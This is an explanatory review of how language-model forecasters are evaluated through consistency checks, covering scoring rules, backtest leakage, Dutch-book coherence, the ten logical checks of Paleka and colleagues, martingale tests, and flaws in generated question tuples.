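# Testing Language-Model Forecasters by the Consistency of Their Answers to Related Questions

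## Why forecasts are hard to grade, and what consistency means

A language-model forecaster is a large language model that returns a probability for a question about a future event, together with its prompt and any tools, such as web search. The usual way to test one is to wait for the events and compare the outcomes with its probabilities. A consistency test can be run without waiting, because the tester asks several logically related questions and checks only whether the answers are compatible.

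*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the 2024 US presidential election. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democratic candidate a 60% chance of winning and, in answer to a separate question, gives the Republican candidate 60% too. Only one of them can win, so the two chances can add up to at most 100%. These add up to 120%, so we can tell that at least one of them must be too high without knowing who won.

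A trader could profit from this mistake if the forecaster had to bet at its own odds. The trader would sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 on a Democratic win and one that pays $1 on a Republican win. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. But the contradiction does not show which of the two numbers is wrong, or by how much. The true chances might be 60% and 40%, or 5% and 95%.

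### How forecasts are normally graded

Ordinary grading uses a scoring rule to compare the stated probability with the question's resolution, the yes-or-no answer it receives once the outcome is known. The standard rule in this field is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster that gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to an event that does not misses by 0.2 and 0.3, so its Brier score is (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065. A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster with two 60% answers misses by 0.4 on the winning party and by 0.6 on the losing one, so whichever party wins, it scores (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26, slightly worse than if it had answered 50% to both questions.

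The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets its best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to an event. If it assigns 70% and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast is on the right side of 50%, gives no such incentive, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit.

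Researchers also report calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, as an example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows. In a conclave of 100 cardinals, one will become pope. A forecaster that gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Its calibration is much worse, because 20% of the candidates it gave 10% win, but its forecast is clearly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors this second forecast, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

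An average Brier score also depends heavily on the mix of questions, so scores from different question sets are not comparable. If events of a certain kind happen a share *b* of the time, a forecaster that always predicts *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. In a test made up half of each, the average is about 0.149. Predicting the rare events perfectly lowers it only to 0.125, while a modest improvement on the coin flips, from 0.25 to 0.15, lowers it to about 0.10.

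### Why grading is slow, and why backtests leak

All of these measures can be computed only after a question resolves. That wait is tolerable for a question about next month, but a forecast about 2040 can't be graded yet, and questions about distant years often matter most to people making long-term decisions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues therefore built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which let a tester score a model years before the first Brier score is available.

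The common shortcut is backtesting, in which the tester picks a past date, tries to limit the model to information from before it, and asks about events that have happened since. The tester can score the forecasts immediately, but the model may have already seen the answers, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues document several ways this can happen.

One is through training data. Developers publish a cutoff date, after which a model should know nothing, to warn users about stale answers, but they do not guarantee it. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff of one version of its GPT-4o model, and the model had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, the model gave the meeting's exact date, November 15. They concede this could have been a lucky guess, since the press was already discussing a November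 visit in October.

Search engines can also leak later information into a backtest. Many forecasters look up news before they answer, so the tester restricts the search to old pages. But websites edit articles without changing the date on them, and sidebars and comments can contain later news. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, returned a page dated January 2024 that already mentioned the prize. Even when every page is truly old, the order of the results can leak information, because today's search engine ranks old pages by what later turned out to matter. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

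The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a backtest in 2025 includes a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows it is being graded in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled yet. In a test set published by Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In another test set, the share was at least 10%.

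As Paleka, Goel and colleagues acknowledge, none of this proves that any particular model's score is inflated. But it does give a good backtest result a second possible explanation, which an outsider can rarely rule out. According to Epoch AI's description, ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Its forecasts therefore can't be graded until those outcomes are known.

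### How good AI forecasters are now

For a while, models could also be measured against skilled human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier ForecastBench update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, ranked superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) ahead of every model. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

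Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a separate contest between a team of ten professional human forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. Metaculus reported that the bots scored −20.03 per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer 2026 score was −0.26, far too small a gap to count as a human lead, although the four best individual entrants were all human.

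Sources disagree about how much parity means. The institute notes that the superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, adds that they worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that make them good. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises what may be the more serious doubt. On ForecastBench's market questions, both human and machine forecasters could see a recent market price, and 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. Much of a good score there could come from staying close to a price that others had worked out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but reports that experts still put it behind superforecasters on conditional ones (if this happens, how likely is that?).

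Even on the cautious reading, human forecasters are no longer a clear standard for grading models. When good human forecasters were plainly better than models, a tester could compare a model's answer about 2040 with theirs and attribute most of the difference to the model's error. If the two are about equally accurate, a difference shows only that at least one of them is wrong. This makes a test that relies on neither outcomes nor experts more useful, provided that it measures something related to accuracy.

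### Consistent and coherent

A consistency check consists of a logical relation between questions and the condition it imposes on their probabilities. The simplest relation is negation. If one question asks whether an event will happen and the other asks whether it will not, the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues require every possible combination of outcomes to satisfy the condition, with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0, so a violation is always the forecaster's error, however the questions resolve. They use ten such relations and run each check on a tuple, a set of questions related in the required way.

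A forecaster is consistent if it passes the particular checks that the tester ran. It is coherent, which is a stronger property, if at least one probability distribution fits all of its answers. Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. The forecaster passes every check on one or two candidates, because each candidate's chances of winning and losing add up to 100%, and any two candidates' chances of winning add up to only 80%. But it is incoherent, because the three chances of winning add up to 120%, which no probability distribution allows.

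The two central studies differ in how much of coherence they test. Paleka and colleagues test selected relations, one tuple of questions at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, take a fixed set of events and test every constraint that coherence places on the probabilities of those events. The result still depends on which events they ask about. A forecaster that has answered only one question is coherent whatever probability it gave, and asking more questions can expose a contradiction but cannot remove one.

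### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Checking coherence directly would mean searching for a suitable probability distribution. Another way to check it uses the trader from the election example. Each stated probability is treated as a price, so a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents when the forecaster gives the event a 60% chance. The trader can buy or sell any tickets at these prices. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes the trader a profit whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who gave "coherent" its technical meaning in 1937, proved that the probabilities given to a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them.

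One half of the theorem is easy to see. If all the prices come from a single probability distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, so it cannot make money in every case. The other half is that incoherent prices always allow the trader a guaranteed profit. With the three candidates at 40% each, the trader sells the forecaster one ticket on each, collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1. If the prices had added up to less than $1, the trader would have bought all three tickets instead.

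Philosophers have long argued over what this shows about rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a "sure loss" is a loss only if somebody places the bets and settles them, and a person with incoherent beliefs can simply decline to bet. Testing a language model does not depend on settling that argument, because nobody bets against the model, and Andrews and Sarkar treat the imaginary profit purely as a measure of incoherence. To apply the theorem, though, the tester must treat all the answers as the assessments of a single agent, an assumption Andrews (2026) makes explicit in *Revealed Rationality*. If the model answers each question in a fresh session, with no memory of the others, treating it as a single agent is the tester's decision.

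De Finetti's theorem does not depend on what actually happens, so a tester can apply it before any question resolves, but a coherent forecaster can still be useless. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. An incoherent forecaster can also have a better Brier score than a coherent one, as in the conclave example. The uninformative forecaster is coherent because it gives every cardinal 1%, which adds up to exactly 100%. The better-informed forecaster has the better Brier score, but if its figures are exact, they add up to 97.5%. It is therefore incoherent, and a trader could buy a ticket on every cardinal for a total of 97.5 cents and collect $1.

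So a coherent forecaster can be inaccurate, and an incoherent one can still beat a coherent rival. Still, the forecaster with two 60% answers was bound to score worse than one that answered 50% twice, and Paleka and colleagues prove more generally that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average whatever the outcome. Real models also seldom give forecasts as extreme as those of the model that is certain about every stock. Whatever makes a model good at forecasting may also make it less likely to contradict itself. If so, a tester could learn something about its accuracy years before the events. The question is whether forecasters that contradict themselves less also predict better in practice.

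## The logical relations that are tested

### From software testing to forecasting

The idea behind consistency checks comes from software testing. Testers normally compare a program's output with the right answer, but for many programs nobody knows the right answer. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed comparing such a program's outputs on related inputs instead.

One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points, x and y, in a network of two-way links. In a large network, a person can't easily tell whether a route is the shortest. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare. If the route passes through a third point, the tester can also run the program on each leg, and the two lengths must add up to the total. A mismatch proves that the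 program has a bug, but a match doesn't prove that the answers are right, because the program may have made the same mistake both times.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this method to machine-learning models whose decisions people cannot grade, either because the model outperforms every human or because the event it predicts has not happened yet. They tested chess engines, which should rate a position and its mirror image equally, and legal models, which should not switch from denying bail to granting it when a crime is added to the defendant's record. They also tested forecasts by two OpenAI models against four rules. The forecasts violated all four, and violated Bayes' rule most often.

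The negation check asks whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 and, separately, whether half or fewer will be. The paraphrase check asks in two different wordings whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50% by 2035, and the answers must match. The monotonicity check asks for forecasts of the same quantity at several dates. For example, the forecast number of people who have climbed Mount Everest must not fall between 2028 and 2032, and the forecast men's 100-metre record must not rise.

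The fourth check uses Bayes' rule. For events A and B, the probability of A given B times the probability of B must equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A, because both products are the chance that A and B both happen. If A has a 40% chance, B has a 50% chance, and B has a 75% chance given A, then the chance of both is 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%. The probability of A given B must be 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%.

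### The ten checks

In Paleka and colleagues' notation, R is the relation between the questions and S is the condition on their probabilities. Writing p(x) for the forecaster's probability on question x, a consistency check is:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(p(x₁), …, p(xₙ))

In the negation check, R means that x₂ is the negation of x₁, and S means that p(x₁) + p(x₂) = 1. The tester writes questions that satisfy R, then looks for answers that violate S.

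For most of the checks, S must hold because a coherent forecaster's probability is a weighted average over the possible outcomes, with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0. In every outcome exactly one of "A" and "not A" happens, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The checks with conditional questions use the definition of conditional probability, in which the chance of B given A is the chance of both divided by the chance of A. If A does not happen, Paleka and colleagues count a question that begins "if A happens" as void, neither a yes nor a no.

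The table lists Paleka and colleagues' ten checks with invented examples about the 2028 US presidential election. A is "a Democrat wins", B is "a woman wins" and C is "turnout is above 60%". The answers in the last column are in the same order as the questions.

| Check | Condition | Questions | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | Will a Democrat win? Will someone other than a Democrat win? | 50%, 60% |
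| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A′), where A′ rewords A | Will a Democrat win? Will the winner be a Democrat? | 50%, 60% |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | Will a Democrat win? Will a woman win? Will the winner be a Democrat, a woman or both? Will a Democratic woman win? | 50%, 30%, 60%, 10% (80% against 70%) |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | Will the winner be a Democrat, a woman or both? Will a Democrat win? Will a woman who is not a Democrat win? | 70%, 50%, 10% (70% against 60%) |
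| Consequence | p(X) ≤ p(A), where X implies A | Will a Democrat win with at least 300 electoral votes? Will a Democrat win? | 45%, 40% |
| And | max(p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | Will a Democrat win? Will a woman win? Will a Democratic woman win? | 50%, 30%, 35% (at most 30% allowed) |
| Or | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | Will a Democrat win? Will a woman win? Will the winner be a Democrat, a woman or both? | 50%, 30%, 45% (at least 50% required) |
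| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | Will a Democrat win? If a Democrat wins, will it be a woman? Will a Democratic woman win? | 50%, 40%, 30% (20% against 30%) |
| Double conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | Will a Democrat win? If so, will it be a woman? If a Democratic woman wins, will turnout be above 60%? Will a Democratic woman win with turnout above 60%? | 50%, 40%, 50%, 20% (10% against 20%) |
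| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given C) × p(C) + p(A given not C) × (1 − p(C)) | Will a Democrat win? Will turnout be above 60%? If it is, will a Democrat win? If it is not, will a Democrat win? | 50%, 50%, 70%, 50% (50% against 60%) |

The table omits two of Fluri and colleagues' checks, Bayes' rule and monotonicity. Paleka and colleagues have no separate check for Bayes' rule because the last three rows already cover conditional probabilities. They describe monotonicity as a version of the consequence check that applies to quantities, and mention it as a possible extension. The consequence check already covers monotonicity in yes-or-no questions, since anything that happens before 2028 also happens before 2030.

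### What the checks can and cannot catch

The first four checks in the table are equalities between sums, so once the forecaster has answered all but one of the questions, only one value for the last answer passes. If the forecaster gives a Democratic win 60%, it must give all other outcomes combined exactly 40%. An error in one answer therefore makes the forecaster fail the check unless an error in another answer cancels it.

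Some errors do cancel. Suppose a forecaster starts from coherent probabilities but moves every answer halfway toward 50%. An 80% probability for an event becomes 65%, and the 20% for its negation becomes 35%. The two still add up to 100%. The paraphrase and and-or checks miss this error too, because they have the same number of probabilities on each side. The but check usually catches it, because it has one probability on the left and two on the right. For example, coherent answers of 60% on the left and 50% and 10% on the right become 55% on the left and 50% and 30% on the right, which add up to 80%.

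Psychologists have seen a similar pattern in people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, test language models with equations of this kind, which researchers had earlier used on human judgments. People's deviations depend on the balance of positive and negative terms in the equation, and Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 50% to everything would deviate similarly. A failed "but" check may therefore mean that the answers are too close to 50%, even if the forecaster handles "or" and "not" correctly.

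The consequence, "and" and "or" checks are inequalities, so they allow a range of answers. For example, let A be a Democrat winning an election and B a woman winning it. A Democratic woman cannot be more likely to win than a Democrat, so p(A and B) ≤ p(A). If p(A) is 60%, any answer from 0% to 60% satisfies this. The full "and" check is stricter because it also uses p(B), but if p(B) is 50%, it still accepts any answer from 10% to 50%. If the right answer is 30%, a forecaster can be wrong by 20 points in either direction and still pass. The range is narrower when one of the events is rare. If p(A) is 5%, the answer must be between 0% and 5%.

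In the and-or row of the table, the forecaster gives 50% and 30% for the two original questions, 60% for "or" and 10% for "and". These answers satisfy the inequalities, since the and check allows 0% to 30% for "and" and the or check allows 50% to 80% for "or". Only the and-or check, which uses all four answers together, detects the contradiction.

The width of the allowed range does not fully explain how often models fail, though. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the "and" check on about a quarter of the tuples, the "or" check on nearly half, and the negation check on more than half. Yet the "and" and "or" checks allow equally wide ranges for any given p(A) and p(B).

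The last three checks multiply probabilities and require the forecaster to estimate how likely one event is if another has happened. They are also equalities, but their sensitivity to errors depends on the probabilities involved. If A has a 50% chance, changing the probability of B given A from 25% to 75% changes the product from 12.5% to 37.5%. If A has only a 4% chance, the same change moves the product from 1% to 3%. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about what follows from an unlikely event but violate the equality by only two percentage points.

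Relations beyond these ten can also be tested. Paleka and colleagues suggest asking a model which of two events is more likely and comparing its answer with the probabilities the model gave for each. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests two models on cases in which exactly one of three labels applies, so "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same thing. The probabilities for the two wordings differed by 6 percentage points on average for one model and by nearly 11 for the other. This is logically a paraphrase check, but rewording sentences alone would not produce it, because the two descriptions are equivalent only when X, Y and Z are the only possibilities.

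### Selected checks and exhaustive tests

Incoherent answers can pass every check in a selected set, so Andrews and Sarkar instead test every constraint on a fixed set of events.

The tester first lists every outcome that the events can distinguish, called atoms. In one atom from Andrews's *Revealed Rationality*, it rains tomorrow in Boston but not in New York, and Boston gets at least an hour of sun. Three yes-or-no facts like these produce up to eight atoms. Each event is a set of atoms. The forecaster's answers are coherent exactly when the tester can give every atom a weight of zero or more such that all the weights add up to 1 and the weights of the atoms in each event add up to the probability stated for it. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, either finds such weights or shows that none exist.

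Andrews and Sarkar use stock returns, whose logical structure is known in advance. They divide a stock's next-day return into four ranges and ask about all 14 events that can be built from them, excluding the impossible and certain events. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of less than one, and 81.67% to a return in either range, although the first two probabilities add up to 78.33%. The "but" check would have caught this contradiction if the tester had happened to choose these three events, while the linear program finds it without anyone having to choose them.

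Other contradictions appear only among three or more events. Suppose a forecaster is asked which of three parties will join a country's next government. It gives each party a 50% chance of joining, and each pair of parties a 10% chance of both joining. The answers about any two parties are coherent. For parties A and B, the chances are 10% that both join, 40% that only A does, 40% that only B does and 10% that neither does. These add up to 100%, so every check on A and B can pass, as can every check on the other two pairs. Even the double conditional check, which involves all three parties, can pass, for instance if the forecaster gives a 0% chance that all three join.

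Yet no probability distribution fits all six answers. To see why, count the parties that join and subtract the number of pairs that join together:

| Parties that join | Pairs that join together | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The difference is never more than 1, so its average cannot be more than 1. But the forecaster's answers imply an average of 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.2. A trader could sell the forecaster a ticket paying $1 on each party for a total of $1.50 and buy a ticket paying $1 on each pair for a total of 30 cents. When the government forms, the trader would owe at most $1 net, and so would make at least 20 cents.

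An exhaustive test would detect this contradiction because no weights for the eight atoms would fit the answers. Answers that pass only selected checks could still be incoherent, but *Revealed Rationality* explains that if a forecaster's answers pass the exhaustive test, no further test can show them to be incoherent.

That guarantee covers only the answers collected, and if the events have no logical connection, the test cannot detect any inconsistency. The tester must also know which outcomes are possible, which is easy for ranges of stock returns and harder for questions about wars or elections. The number of atoms can double with every yes-or-no event added, so ten events can have 1,024 atoms. Andrews and Sarkar's main tests contain no conditional questions, while three of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks depend on them. Selected checks therefore remain useful for questions written in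 ordinary language, where a tester may know how two or three events are related but cannot list every possible outcome.

### Checks over time

These checks all compare answers to different questions at a single point in time, but a forecaster can also contradict itself over time. Suppose it gives an event a 70% probability today but expects, from what it already knows, to give 80% next week. It already has reason to give 80%, so it should do so today.

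News can still move the forecast from 70% to 80% or 40%. If the rise is three times as likely as the fall, the average of the later forecasts is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, the same as the original forecast. A sequence whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The expected evidence check tests the same idea at a single moment by comparing today's probability with the average of the probabilities the forecaster would give after learning C or "not C". A martingale test uses the forecaster's actual later answers instead of its answers to "if" questions.

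A single revision cannot violate the martingale property, because almost any change could be a response to surprising news. One failed negation check proves an error, but here the tester has to look for a pattern across many revisions. The tester still does not have to wait for the events' outcomes. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows that a tester can check a form of calibration for successive forecasts of the same event from the revisions alone.

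He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for such a pattern within a model's reasoning. They took the view a model expressed early in its reasoning as its prior belief and the view it expressed later as its updated one, and had a separate model rate each on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line to the results:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, should be zero because the starting belief should not predict the change. A positive score means models tend to revise high probabilities upward relative to low ones, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.04, a probability that starts 50 percentage points higher than another gets a revision that is 2 points higher on average at each reasoning step.

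He and colleagues tested six models with three kinds of instructions on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups. On forecasting questions, it was positive in all 18 setups and significantly so in 15. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

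Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If a prior is rated too high by chance, the later rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope down. But a rater that consistently read later reasoning as more confident could produce a positive slope. Other models and two human raters largely agreed with the main rater, but raters can share a bias. The score can also miss violations. If every forecast rose by five points regardless of where it started, the changes would be completely predictable, but the slope would be zero.

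Setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. A forecaster that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, so these forecasters were at best slightly better than that. The comparison is therefore little evidence about whether the Martingale Score could separate good forecasters from very good ones.

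Models can also make the opposite mistake of reacting too strongly to new information. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B was given 40 past values of a randomly generated series and forecast the next ones. The experiment tested whether the model's revisions predicted its errors. Upward revisions tended to leave the forecast too high, especially in series where shocks fade quickly. Unlike a martingale test, this one requires comparing each forecast with the outcome.

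A purer version of the martingale test has the model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers add no information about the world, so the model's probabilities should not drift on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations on artificial tasks with simple random data, and concluded that language models do not in general update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.

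In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions and two small open models. In their main example, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers reduced the early drift by showing the model a few answers it had given independently, or by training its early probabilities to match its later ones.

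Less drift did not reliably mean better calibration. Kim and colleagues compared one version of the trained model, shown a single earlier answer, with the original model asked directly. On one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.123 for the trained model and 0.246 for the original, but on another it was 0.194 for the trained model and 0.125 for the original. They conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. A forecaster that ignored all news and never changed its answers would satisfy the property.

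## Writing the related questions and putting them to the model

A consistency check works only if the questions are related in exactly the way the tester assumes. If a question and its supposed negation can both resolve yes, a forecaster can give each of them 60% without contradicting itself. Questions with exact logical relationships are hard to write in ordinary language, and the way a tester puts them to a model also affects how often the answers conflict.

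### Where the questions come from

Paleka and colleagues build the related questions from ordinary forecasting questions, called base questions. Each question has a short title, such as "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", and a longer body that states what counts as a yes.

Some base questions come from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. The researchers collected more than 500 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. GPT-4o then checked whether each question's title matched its body, its criteria were precise and it was about real events, and 242 questions passed.

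For a larger set, the researchers collected 1,019 news articles from July and August 2024 and used language models to turn them into 221 usable questions. One article reported that Joe Biden had confirmed his candidacy, and a later one reported that he had withdrawn. These would have produced questions with contradictory answers, so the researchers removed older articles that closely resembled newer ones.

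Questions written from news tend to resolve yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. To balance the set, the researchers had GPT-4o change one or two details in each question, such as turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. This produced 4,763 questions. A model with web access looked up the answers, and the researchers discarded questions it could not settle or where its answer contradicted the original article. That left 2,621 questions for building tuples, and they used 1,000 of these to measure accuracy. All of these questions come from at most 221 originals, so they cover far fewer separate topics than there are questions.

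In their later work on backtesting, Paleka, Goel and colleagues call this rebalancing an incomplete fix. They point out that questions written from news can be so specific that any reasonable forecaster would answer "no" without thinking much about the future. Such questions are also weak tests of some kinds of consistency. For example, a forecaster that gives 1% to each of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" passes both the "and" and "or" checks.

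GPT-4o wrote new questions about the more distant future from topic labels such as "Brazil" or "NBA", with six existing questions as examples of style. The benchmark of 3,000 checks that resolve by 2028 uses 900 such questions.

Any fixed question set also loses value once newer models have training data from after its creation, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes. This affects consistency tests as well as accuracy tests. A model that has memorized every outcome can answer each question with 0% or 100%, and its answers will be consistent because true outcomes never contradict one another. A 2026 model tested on questions from 2024 could therefore look more consistent than it would be on questions it has to forecast.

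### From base questions to answers

Negation and paraphrase checks need only one base question, but most checks combine two or three. Random combinations would often be absurd. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. For each check, they therefore had a model rate 2,000 candidate combinations from 0 to 10 on how much sense it made to consider the questions together, and kept the top 200. This probably makes the test harder as well as more natural. A forecaster can find the chance of two unrelated events both happening by multiplying their probabilities, but with related events it also has to judge how one affects the other.

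One published tuple for the "and" check shows the remaining steps. The first base question asks whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before January 1, 2028. The second asks whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy by the same date. GPT-4o wrote the combined question, which lists the two events as (a) and (b) and asks whether both will occur before that date.

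GPT-4o also writes a body for each combined question. The researchers instruct it to keep every relevant detail from both originals, because the forecaster will see the combined question on its own. Ordinary code sets the resolution date, for example to the later of the two original dates. A separate call to GPT-4o then checks the finished tuple and rejects it if the questions do not have the intended relation.

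The forecaster receives each of the three questions in a separate query. In the simplest setup, it returns only a number between 0 and 1. In another, it reasons first, and a smaller model extracts the probability from its answer. Suppose the forecaster gives the American law 10%, the Canadian policy 40% and the combination 15%. The combination can't be more likely than the American law alone, which is at 10%, so the answers fail the check by five percentage points.

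Most forecasters in the study answered 500 tuples for each of the ten checks, 200 built from the websites' questions and 300 from the news questions. One tuple from each check adds up to 30 questions, so a full run requires 15,000 answers from a forecaster if it reuses none. Because of the cost, the researchers ran OpenAI's o1-preview on only 50 tuples per check.

The researchers could have avoided some of the rewriting by giving the forecaster the original questions unchanged and stating how to combine them. They decided against it partly because models might respond differently to such an unnatural format. Their combined questions read more like ones people would ask, but whether they have the intended logical relationship to the originals depends on how well GPT-4o rewrites the criteria.

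### When the questions are at fault

A faulty tuple can produce a false violation, where a forecaster fails the check even though its probabilities are compatible. Several of Paleka and colleagues' example questions show how this could happen.

The title of the Mars question specifies a landing "before 2030", but under its body text a landing as late as December 31, 2030 counts. Suppose a model writes the negation from the title alone, as "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars before 2030?" If SpaceX first lands people there in June 2030, both questions resolve yes. A forecaster that sees a 5% chance of a first landing during 2030 should give probabilities for the two questions that add up to 105%.

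Default rules can cause the opposite error. One example is whether India will report a successful winter crop of wheat and rapeseed, a question that resolves "no" if there is too little data. If the negation has the same rule, missing data makes both questions resolve "no". A forecaster that assigns 60% to success, 30% to failure and 10% to missing data should then answer 60% and 30%, which add up to only 90%.

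The crop question also has two definitions of success. It first requires yields at or above the five-year average, then requires production at least 5% above average. If yields and production are both 2% above average, the crop meets only the first definition. A forecaster could reasonably apply one definition to the original question and the other to a paraphrase, and so give them different probabilities. The Pakistan version has the same flaw, because GPT-4o changed the country and the crops but kept the definitions.

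Deadlines are another risk when a tuple combines questions with different dates. Suppose one question is whether a bill will pass by June and another is whether a court will rule by August. If the combined question is whether both will happen by August, a bill that passes in July also counts. The combined outcome can then be more likely than the bill passing by June, which is impossible under the "and" check. The instruction to keep every detail should prevent this if the model follows it.

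A forecaster can fail a conditional check even when the question is worded correctly, because it may read "given that" as asking about the condition's effect. Suppose a tester asks whether a football club will be relegated, given that it sacks its manager. Clubs usually sack managers in bad seasons, so a sacking is evidence that the club is in trouble. A forecaster might put the chance of a sacking at 40% and the chance of relegation if that happens at 50%, so the chance of both is 20%. But if it considers what effect a new manager would have, it might answer the conditional question with 25%. Multiplying that by 40% gives 10% rather than 20%, so the forecaster fails the check. It has misread the question, but its probabilities for the club may still be consistent.

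The checking step should catch many badly written tuples, but it can also make mistakes. For the consequence check, the researchers give GPT-4o worked examples of valid and invalid implications. One correctly shows that if half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, it does not follow that Asia has at least 3 billion people, because the world's population could have changed. In another, the inference that a computer must be connected to the internet if it can receive email is treated as valid, although it could receive email over a closed office network. GPT-4o also both writes and checks the tuples, so it may miss the same problem twice.

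Paleka and colleagues reviewed generated base questions by hand to improve their prompts, and they found that the model that looked up the answers was wrong less than 5% of the time. About half of its apparent errors came from contradictory information online. But they give no error rate for the tuples that passed the check, so when a model fails a quarter of its "and" tuples, a reader can't tell how many of those failures come from flaws in the questions.

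All forecasters answer questions from the same pool of tuples, so faulty tuples should distort comparisons between models less than they distort failure rates. They could still favor the wrong model. If two questions in a tuple have mismatched deadlines, a model that uses only the titles might pass the consistency check, while a model that follows the criteria carefully answers each question correctly and fails.

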